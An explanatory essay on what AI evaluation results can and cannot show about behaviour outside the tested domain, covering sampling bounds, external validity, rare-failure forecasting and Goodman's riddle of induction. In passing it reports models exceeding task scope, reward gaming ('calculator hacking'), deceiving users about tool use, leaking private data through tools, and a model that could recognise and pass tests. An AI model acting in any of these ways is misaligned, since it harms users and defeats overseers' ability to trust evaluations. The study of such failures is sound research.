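# How far AI evaluation results support claims about behaviour outside the tested domain

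## What an evaluation shows and what is claimed from it

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks, then record and score what it does. Developers use the results to compare models and to decide whether one is fit for release, and regulators and customers read them too. An evaluation covers some tasks, in some settings, with one version of the system, but most of these readers want to know how the system will behave with other people, on other work or after the next update. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long studied how far a finite set of observations supports conclusions about cases that were not observed. The problem is more serious for language models (programs trained on large amounts of text that respond in text), because people use the same model in thousands of ways that no test designer had in mind.

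In an invented example, the maker of a customer-service assistant runs 1,000 test chats in English, each with one message and one reply, and checks every reply for another customer's data. No reply contains any. The maker then gives the assistant tools that look up customer accounts, puts it on a company's website, and states that it "protects customer data".

The observation here is 1,000 replies from one version of the assistant. The measurement is the maker's count of disclosures in those replies, zero in 1,000, which depends on a rule for what counts as a disclosure. The claim is the sentence about protecting customer data. Each can be faulty while the others are sound. A checker that searches for card numbers will miss a reply confirming that somebody's neighbour has an account. Once the assistant has tools, it can also disclose data through them, which a check of its replies will not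 detect. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a set of 2,150 test cases for agents that use several tools, therefore records every tool call and what the agent put into it. Models completed between 92% and 98% of its synthetic business tasks, but completion rates alone could not show whether the models had given a tool data it did not need.

If the assistant had no access to another customer's record, it could not have disclosed one, and the zero would reflect the test's design rather than the assistant's behaviour. This section assumes, in the maker's favour, that the testers included a second customer's record in the text the assistant received with each chat.

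Even so, getting from the result of zero to the claim takes several steps. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes four: generalising a result to further cases, interpreting it as evidence of a capability, extrapolating it to new tasks, and transporting it to another system or site. Each step needs its own evidence, and the maker has offered evidence for at most the first.

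Real announcements contain the same kind of step. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch page for the model, OpenAI wrote that customers "can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It cited, among other tests, an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The two figures give this comparative claim some support on tasks of that design, but the claim covers delegated tasks in general, which are a much larger set.

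### Three domains

The tested domain is the set of tasks, settings and model configurations from which the maker drew the test cases. The claimed domain is the set over which the maker says the behaviour holds. The domain of use is the set in which people use the system. A complete scope claim states that a named behaviour holds across a claimed domain, within a stated error and with a stated confidence. The claim "protects customer data" includes only the behaviour, so readers have to fill in the claimed domain, and the natural reading is that the behaviour holds everywhere.

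| | Tested domain | Claimed domain, as worded | Domain of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | One English message, one reply | Any | Long chats, in whatever language customers write |
| Data within reach | One planted record | Any | Every account the tools can open |
| Permitted actions | Writing a reply | Any | Writing replies and looking up accounts |
| Model and standing instructions | Those of the test day | Any version under the same name | The current version, with later edits |
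| Users | The maker's testers | Anyone | Customers, staff, fraudsters |

Only part of the first row concerns what the chats are about. Customers could still be asking about their accounts while every other entry changed. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much those other entries can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for one model on one set of games with two scaffolds. A scaffold (or harness) is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. With a scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model saved, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting. With a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and 99.9% at a slightly lower one.

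OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure and recommends its own settings to evaluators. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now publishes both kinds of score, since one compares models under equal conditions and the other is closer to how a provider deploys its model. The two are easy to confuse. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% even though the two models had run in different scaffolds.

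Readers often cannot tell what domain was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited a corpus of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, although the experiments tested particular models. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

The customer-data example has a close real counterpart. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tools to query a simulated company's records, then asked them for confidential material, including other customers' contact details and orders. Under the standard system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a chat), nine models refused between 0% and 2.1% of single-turn requests. When the researchers added instructions to decline such requests, GPT-4o refused 34.2% of single-turn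 requests and 26.7% in longer conversations. The tested domain therefore includes the wording of the system prompt and the number of turns. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the figures are not disclosure rates, because the scorer looked for refusals or signs of awareness that the material was confidential. A buyer of the hypothetical assistant still has good reason to ask what instructions it had during the test.

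### Four forms of claim

How much evidence a claim needs depends on its form as well as its domain. One good recording is enough to establish an existence claim, which is a claim that the model can do something. If the assistant reads out a stranger's address in only one of 1,001 chats, that chat shows it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, also treat a completed task as conclusive evidence that a model can do it, but warn that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

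A frequency claim states how often something happens in a population of cases, so it needs a sample that represents that population. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standardised set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real cybersecurity tasks are not drawn from the set, so the 60% may not hold for them. Test cases are even less representative when testers search for failures. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents with access to a user's simulated messages, calendar and lists, and 12 of them leaked inappropriate information in more than half of the scenarios. The scenarios came from an automated search that favoured cases in which other agents had leaked. Goel and Gurevych therefore use the rates to rank the agents, not to estimate how often they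 would leak in deployment.

Someone who claims a bound says only that a rate or an ability is at least, or at most, some value. A customer wants an upper bound on disclosure, and zero failures in 1,000 randomly drawn chats provide one for chats drawn the same way. Upper bounds on capability are harder to establish. Success shows that the model can do at least this much, but failure may only mean that the testers did not find the prompt, tools or extra training that would have brought out the ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes this asymmetry as common knowledge in the field, where a claim that a model cannot do something is considered only as reliable as the testers' efforts to get the model to do it.

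A claim can also be one of absence, such as that the assistant never discloses another customer's data. A single counterexample, meaning observed behaviour inside the claimed domain that contradicts the claim, refutes it, and no finite number of chats without a disclosure can prove it over an open-ended domain. An argument about mechanism could support it. If the account database rejects every look-up outside the logged-in customer's own account, the assistant cannot fetch another customer's record, whatever it tends to do. Most of the support then comes from the database's access rules, and the 1,000 chats add little. The maker's sentence reads most naturally as an absence claim. If challenged, the maker would presumably retreat to claiming a low frequency, which is a different claim supported by different evidence.

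### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get its best performance, while its propensity is what it tends to do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be fully able to find the most productive allocation but still produce poor ones because it favours a certain gender or age.

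They also argue that the two need different mathematics. In the standard model from educational testing, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability. A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak, so for propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

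P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ bound the range in which the task goes well, and A scales the peak to 1. The customer-service assistant fits this shape, since it leaks information if it has too little reticence and refuses to tell a customer her own balance if it has too much. An assistant that refuses everything would get full marks on a test that counts only leaks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used easy multiple-choice questions so that lack of ability would not distort the answers. They found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone.

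Knowing a rule is also a capability, and it does not guarantee a propensity to follow the rule. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-30B recognised privacy norms well when questioned, but when acting through tools it leaked images in over 90% of the cases where sharing was wrong. Skill at the task does not predict restraint either. In Goel and Gurevych's study, among agents that included the required information in more than 75% of scenarios, leakage on the scenarios they attempted ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The maker of the customer-service assistant measured its propensity to leak when it had only one record to leak. The tools then let the assistant do more, and the test chats do not show whether its propensity stayed the same.

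### Construct and external validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem with intelligence and personality tests, and AI evaluation has adopted their vocabulary. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. External validity concerns whether a result holds in settings, populations or times other than those tested. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework on these and three related notions: coverage of the relevant content, agreement with an established standard, and the consequences of using the test. Its central point is that validity is a property of the inference from a score to a particular claim, so the same score can support some claims and not others.

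One example is a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Someone might claim from this result that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The textbook claim concerns a criterion, which a tester can measure directly. The inference is reasonable because the techniques overlap enough, and a sceptic could check it by giving the system the textbook questions. The reasoning claim concerns a construct, an abstract property that testers can measure only through indicators. This construct also includes common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and olympiad scores provide little evidence of these.

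Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) also apply the framework to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, in a policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI*. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised scientific questions in general needs more evidence, and one about general reasoning is largely unsupported. Even the verdict on the narrow claim involves judgement. In the brief, they accept that GPQA results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but in their longer paper they consider this unverified without a comparison to other science tests.

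For the assistant, the construct is protection. Withholding a planted record is only one part of that, which also includes checking who is asking and keeping data out of tool calls that do not need it. Even a perfect definition of protection would not show whether the assistant would still withhold the record every time in a twenty-turn conversation in Spanish, which is a question of external validity.

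Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. After keyword and automated screening, 29 expert reviewers selected and coded 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers judged nearly half of the definitions contested. Only 17.1% drew any test items at random from a defined space of tasks, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sampling figure matters most for claims about untested cases. Bean and colleagues give the example of an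 exam taken without calculators, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam poorly predicts its performance with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues reviewed what benchmark designers wrote, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things. But safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often agreed only weakly. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so the two labels hardly distinguished them. Sharing a scoring method (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) predicted agreement between rankings about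 twice as strongly as sharing a concept did.

Weak agreement does not prove that a safety benchmark is bad, since, as Desai and colleagues point out, bias or refusal may have several parts that need not vary together. General ability may also account for much of the agreement among capability benchmarks. Some benchmarks did match their labels, including one of excessive refusal, which behaved as its designers intended. The result for BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is harder to defend, because model rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell, and a model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result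 that developers report when they release a commercial model.

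## What a finite number of tests can establish

The maker of the customer-service assistant found no disclosures in 1,000 test chats. Suppose that the checker missed nothing and that the chats were an independent random sample of the chats customers will have. The true disclosure rate could still be above zero. If the assistant discloses data in a fraction p of chats, the probability that n independent chats are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test is therefore likely when p is low and unlikely when it is high. To set an upper limit, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

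(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 1,000 clean chats the limit is 0.3%. If customers then use the assistant ten million times, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 disclosures. There may be none, but the test cannot rule out 30,000 at the usual level of confidence. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the maker would need three million clean chats, and ten million uses could still contain ten disclosures.

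The 95% confidence describes the procedure. If the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. That probability would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test. A higher confidence level raises only the numerator, so the bound at 99% is about 4.6/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, where n is the size of the subgroup. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, which is also important for AI tests. If the maker's checker catches only half of all disclosures, 1,000 chats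 with no detected disclosures limit the true rate to 0.6%. The independence of the chats matters even more. Suppose the maker wrote 50 scenarios and reworded each 20 times, and the assistant always treats rewordings alike. The test then contains only 50 independent observations, and the limit is about 6%.

### When the mix of cases changes

The rule of three applies to the population from which the tests came. Suppose the maker runs a larger test, in which the assistant discloses data in 0.1% of short chats and 2% of long ones. Nine-tenths of the test chats are short, but only three-tenths of customers' chats are. The overall rates are:

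Test: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

Use: 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 2% = 1.43%

The assistant behaves the same way in both lines, but the overall rate is almost five times as high in use. Clean results need the same correction. If the original 1,000 clean chats had included 100 long ones, they would be compatible with a rate of about 3% in long chats. Since long chats make up 70% of use, the overall rate could be about 2.1%, seven times the limit the maker would have calculated from all 1,000 chats together.

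Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general form of this calculation and work out when it is legitimate. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in every age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The transport formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

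Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment rather than observe who chooses it. P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. The formula weights the trial's results for each age group by New York's age distribution. For the assistant, z is the kind of chat, x is the use of this assistant, and y is a disclosure.

The calculation works only if the testers covered every kind of case that occurs in use. The maker's original test contained only chats with one message and one reply, so no choice of weights can produce a failure rate for long chats. The failure rate for each kind of case must also be the same in the test and in use, which is harder to check. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this condition can fail with an example that weights by language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency does not influence the treatment's effect, but it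 is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers become proficient at a younger age, people with the same proficiency in the two cities differ in age and therefore respond differently, so weighting by proficiency gives the wrong answer.

Chat length could be a proxy of this kind. The maker's testers might produce long chats by adding small talk, while real chats become long because a customer keeps pressing for something the assistant has refused. The 2% rate measured in the padded chats would then be a poor guide to the rate in the persistent ones, even though both are long. The data on length and disclosures cannot show whether this has happened, because that depends on why the chats are long. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to discuss threats to validity publicly and keep their assumptions private.

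The weights can also be wrong. If the new assistant gives vaguer answers than its predecessor, customers will ask more follow-up questions and the share of long chats will rise. The maker would then need the shares from chats with the new assistant, which old chat logs do not contain.

OpenAI researchers have measured how much each kind of error matters for a real product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), they took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had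 a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would be the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the simulation. In the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had the smaller error in 8. In the worst case, it forecast 1.7 instances per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training objective, and the actual rate was 35.2.

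To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations, which removed any difference in the mix of conversations. The largest errors remained, mainly because the simulated software environment differed from the real one, including tools that did not behave as they do in the product. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The mix of conversations had been fairly stable between releases, and most of the error arose because the rate for a given conversation changed with the software around the model.

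### Many environments at once

A company that sells the assistant to twenty shops would like to state a failure rate for each. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) calculates how much testing this takes. The paper defines a task family as the full set of tasks that a claim is about, which is the same as a claimed domain. The test cases are only evidence about this family. A capability is any quantity that depends only on how the model responds across the whole family, such as the list of average failure rates in every environment or the highest rate on that list.

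Suppose a tester wants to estimate a model's error rate in each of m environments to within ε. Wu and colleagues construct a case where this requires on the order of m/ε² queries. Each environment contains a single question, which the model answers wrongly with a probability slightly above or below one half, as decided by a separate coin toss for each environment. If ε is one percentage point, the tester has to distinguish error rates of 52% and 48%, which takes on the order of 10,000 queries per environment. The answers in one environment give no information about the others, so twenty environments need on the order of 200,000 queries. Estimating only the highest error rate requires no fewer queries, since any of the environments could have it.

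The ε² reflects failure rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. Fewer tests are needed when no failures occur. By the rule of three, 1,000 chats without a failure in each of twenty environments, or 20,000 chats in total, would limit the failure rate in every environment to 0.3%. But if the environments are unrelated, the number of chats needed is still proportional to the number of environments.

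It falls when environments overlap. The tester can draw all the cases from one common distribution q and reuse each result for every environment. When estimating the rate in environment i, the tester multiplies the result for case z by pᵢ(z)/q(z), where pᵢ(z) is the frequency of that case in the environment. These weights correct the mix, but they also magnify chance errors if a case is common in the environment and rare in the test. Wu and colleagues measure the magnification by a quantity called the χ²-radius:

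V = min over q of max over i of E_q[(pᵢ/q − 1)²]

V is the average squared deviation of the weights from 1, for the environment that the best common test serves worst. They prove that on the order of (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε² queries are enough, where δ is the accepted probability that at least one estimate misses its margin.

Suppose, for example, that the twenty shops have the same two kinds of chat, that long chats make up between 10% and 70% of each shop's total, and that long chats in one shop are like those in another. The best common test has 40% long chats, and V is then at most 0.375. Ignoring the logarithm, all twenty shops can share one test about 1.4 times as large as a single shop would need. If the shops had no cases in common, V would be 19, and the shared test would again have to be twenty times as large as a single shop's.

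Wu and colleagues also prove that no testing procedure can avoid the logarithm of m in general. Their proof that V determines the minimum number of tests needs an extra condition on the overlap between the test and the environments, and they leave open whether the result holds without it.

### Errors where nobody looked

The results so far hold for any model, however it works inside, because they concern average rates and the tester samples at random. A developer may make a stricter claim, such as that its assistant never discloses another customer's record or that its model can add any two numbers correctly. Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for claims like these.

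A model takes strings of n bits as input, so it has 2ⁿ possible inputs. The tester wants to estimate, to within M, the number of inputs on which the model fails. A fair coin toss selects one of two models to test. One never fails, and the other fails only on a run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random. T queries hit this run with probability at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ. If that probability is at most 1/4, the tester will usually see no failures from either model and must then give the same estimate for both. No number is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so that estimate is wrong for at least one of the models. Overall, the tester's estimate is wrong with probability at least 3/8.

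With 40-bit inputs, for instance, there are about 1.1 trillion cases. A tester could query 137 million of them and still be unable to distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 2,001 consecutive inputs, even if one wrong verdict in three were acceptable. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help. The faulty model can also be very simple. Wu and colleagues consider only logical circuits below a fixed size, and such a circuit can produce these failures with two comparisons, one for each end of the run.

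This is consistent with the rule of three. If the 137 million queries are a random sample and none fails, the rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2 in 100 million. The faulty model's rate is about 2 in a billion, well below that, and ten million random uses would probably not trigger a failure. The hidden failures still disprove a claim that the model never fails, and they matter if uses are not random, for example when a fraudster is looking for them.

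A program could store the maker's 1,000 test messages, each with a proper reply, and answer any other message by printing a stranger's account details. This look-up table would pass the test exactly as a careful assistant would. The same problem affects positive claims about ability, since a table of exam answers gets full marks and can do nothing else. A model that recognised tests by some sign other than their exact wording would pass in the same way.

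But nobody can build the table without knowing the test messages. If the maker finishes the assistant first and then draws 1,000 messages at random from a large population, a table is extremely unlikely to contain exactly those messages, so the rule of three holds for look-up tables as it does for anything else. The counterexample is strongest against published benchmarks, whose questions may be in a model's training data, and against claims about populations that the tests did not sample.

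### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting failures discards information about how likely each failure was. A model may refuse a harmful request in a test and still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast failures at a larger scale. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's output shows the behaviour in question, which they call the elicitation probability. They can sample many replies to the same query or, for one specific output, calculate the probability directly from the model.

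Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at S(ψ), the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large values, gives reason to expect that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a and b constant. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where S = 1/n. That gives the score which one query in n should exceed, and so a forecast of the most dangerous query among n.

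For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, starting from 100 queries, this fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

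Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text, which takes less computation than measuring the probability that it would give any useful instructions. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and checked them for a key ingredient. There, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that before release would be too expensive.

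*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the highest scores in a test are unlike the highest in deployment. The forecast is reliable only if the line stays nearly straight well beyond the observed scores and the test includes the kinds of input that will be most dangerous in use. A small random sample may miss those inputs. In one of the paper's experiments, a model holds a secret password and users try to extract it. Only 0.32% of the attempts are of an especially effective type. A test of 44 attempts usually contains none of these, so the line describes only the less effective attempts, but a deployment of 891 attempts usually contains at least one.

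They designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real data. From a public collection of chatbot conversations, they took user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, so a developer relying on it would have underestimated the risk.

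Their remedy is to change the model rather than the forecasting method. During additional training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting results on the deployment set from results on the test set. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. They have trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters. The training also needs a large sample containing the rare kinds of input, and a developer cannot include a kind they do not know exists.

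Other researchers estimate rare failures without extrapolating. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for increasingly severe behaviour while tracking how unlikely it is. The tester draws some prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the worst results, generates variations on those, and repeats. If the fraction is one tenth, three rounds lead to behaviour that occurs in about one prompt in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers could estimate the probability of extremely long replies, a costly failure that ordinary prompts seldom cause.

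However, Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution. They generate random points in the space another language model uses to represent words, then convert them to the nearest words or word fragments. This allows fair comparisons between models, but they warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Williams and colleagues use realistic conversations, but too few to measure the rarest behaviour.

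### Worst-case theorems and trained models

Wu and colleagues' impossibility result covers every circuit below a certain size, including circuits that no training process would produce, so it may have little bearing on language models. Nobody trains an assistant by hiding a run of failures at a random position, and errors in trained models may follow patterns that a tester can exploit.

Wu and colleagues give an example of how much such patterns could help. A parity function reports whether the number of ones in certain positions of a bit string is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a model known to compute some parity function cannot be wrong on only a few inputs. If it computes the wrong one, 20 random inputs will expose the error with probability above 99.999%. Language models are not parity functions, but if training rules out isolated failures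 even approximately, a modest test could support a much stronger claim than the impossibility result suggests.

The forecasts are some evidence that it does. Williams and colleagues' results are weak evidence, because sampling from nearly the same population predicts average rates for any model, including a look-up table. Jones and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They predicted probabilities higher than any they had observed, which works only if the worst cases continue the pattern of the milder ones.

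There are also reasons to take the theorem seriously. Its faulty circuit needs only two comparisons, so a training bias towards simple solutions would not rule it out. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, though they have not proved any. The failure of the forecasts on toxic messages resembles a milder form of the theorem's construction, because the dangerous inputs were too rare to appear in the test and too different from the others to predict.

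The theorem shows that a clean test record cannot rule out hidden failures without a bridging assumption, though it gives no reason to think such failures are common in trained models. A bridging assumption is a premise that extends a result from the tested domain to an untested one, and here it would be that training makes failures on untested inputs resemble those on tested ones. The sceptic is probably right that this often holds for familiar kinds of input. The evidence is much weaker for rare kinds, and a small test is likely to contain none of them.

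## What must be assumed to carry a result into an untested domain

The maker of the customer-service assistant tested it without tools and makes a claim about a website where it has them. The reasoning from one to the other has three lines:

1. The assistant withheld another customer's record in test chats without tools.
2. Chats on the website resemble the test chats in the respects that matter.
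3. The assistant will therefore withhold other customers' records on the website.

Line 2 is a bridging assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. The 1,000 clean chats support line 1 but are no evidence for line 2, because they would have come out the same whether or not the website chats resemble them. Another 10,000 chats of the same kind would not help. The respects that matter are the features of a chat that affect the assistant's behaviour, so anyone who asserts line 2 claims to know something about what that behaviour depends on. Reweighting the results to match the mix of cases in use does not remove the assumption, because it works only if each kind of case has the same failure rate in testing and in use.

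Developers often leave line 2 out. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* observes that researchers and practitioners "expect (or hope)" that a model which does well on one dataset will do well on others designed for the same task. Researchers also often try a change in training on a small model to learn what it would do to a large one. For this inference, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states the premise as a numbered assumption that the change has the same effect under both training recipes, so a reader can ask what supports it.

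Logic cannot supply the missing premise because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, deduction establishes no relationship between seen and unseen data. Every human or machine that extrapolates relies on assumptions about how the two are related. Machine-learning researchers call these assumptions the learner's inductive bias.

### Rival descriptions of the same record

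In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the difficulty goes beyond a shortage of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces his argument with two inferences of the same form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is.

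Goodman then invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t.

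Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. He used a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. An appeal to simplicity meets the same objection, because Goodman held that what counts as simple depends on the language, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports.

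Every clean reply in the test fits the hypothesis that the assistant protects data, but also the rival hypothesis that it protects data in chats without tools and discloses data when it has tools. Without a further premise, the record supports only what the two hypotheses share, which is that the assistant protects data in chats without tools. Reynolds draws the same lesson for benchmarks. Success on a set of legal questions fits "general legal reasoning", but it also fits "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied", and more questions written to the same rule may never distinguish between the two. Adding mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles does not settle the matter either if every task is short, has a familiar format and needs no tools.

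Nobody has a reason to think that emeralds will turn out blue after t, but the rival hypothesis about the assistant could easily be true. The assistant's training might have included thousands of examples of declining to write out a stranger's details and very few of leaving those details out of a tool call. One model in *MPCI-Bench* behaved much as the rival hypothesis predicts, recognising privacy norms when questioned and then leaking images through tools.

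Goodman's own solution was to prefer, when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one whose words are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in past predictions. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue". "Protects customer data" is well entrenched as a description of people, since a clerk who refuses to read out a file will usually refuse to email it too, but people have not been applying it to language models for long. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that its success with people will carry over to models. Image-recognition networks can make gross errors when someone alters a picture slightly, and researchers attribute this to the networks' use of features that humans cannot understand. If a language model relies on such features too, the categories in which its behaviour is regular may be ones that no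 language has a word for.

The name of the product raises a similar problem. Chow quotes another term Goodman invented, "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before time t and to roses examined later. A brand name works in much the same way when it refers to one model before an update and a different one afterwards, so a generalisation about "the assistant" may combine two things with little in common.

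In learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning, the response to Goodman is Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) warns that this can fail. Its example is a hiring system trained on twenty years of decisions biased against women, where a simple rule that fits the decisions may just continue the bias. For the assistant, "protects data" is shorter in English than its rival, but training does not search through English sentences, and the rule simplest for a network to learn may take a paragraph to describe.

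### Facts about the subject

Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that philosophers have wrongly looked to the form of inductive inferences for their justification, which comes from facts about the subject matter. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The inferences have the same form, yet chemists accept the one about bismuth after a few measurements and would not accept the one about wax. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

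Norton calls a fact of this kind a material postulate and holds that every sound induction rests on one. No rule of inference works everywhere, because the facts that make it reliable hold only in particular domains. These facts may also have exceptions; Norton notes that sulphur, though an element, has several forms with different melting points. In a later book, he stresses that the facts must actually be true of the domain, so a sincere but mistaken belief about the assistant's database would not warrant any inference.

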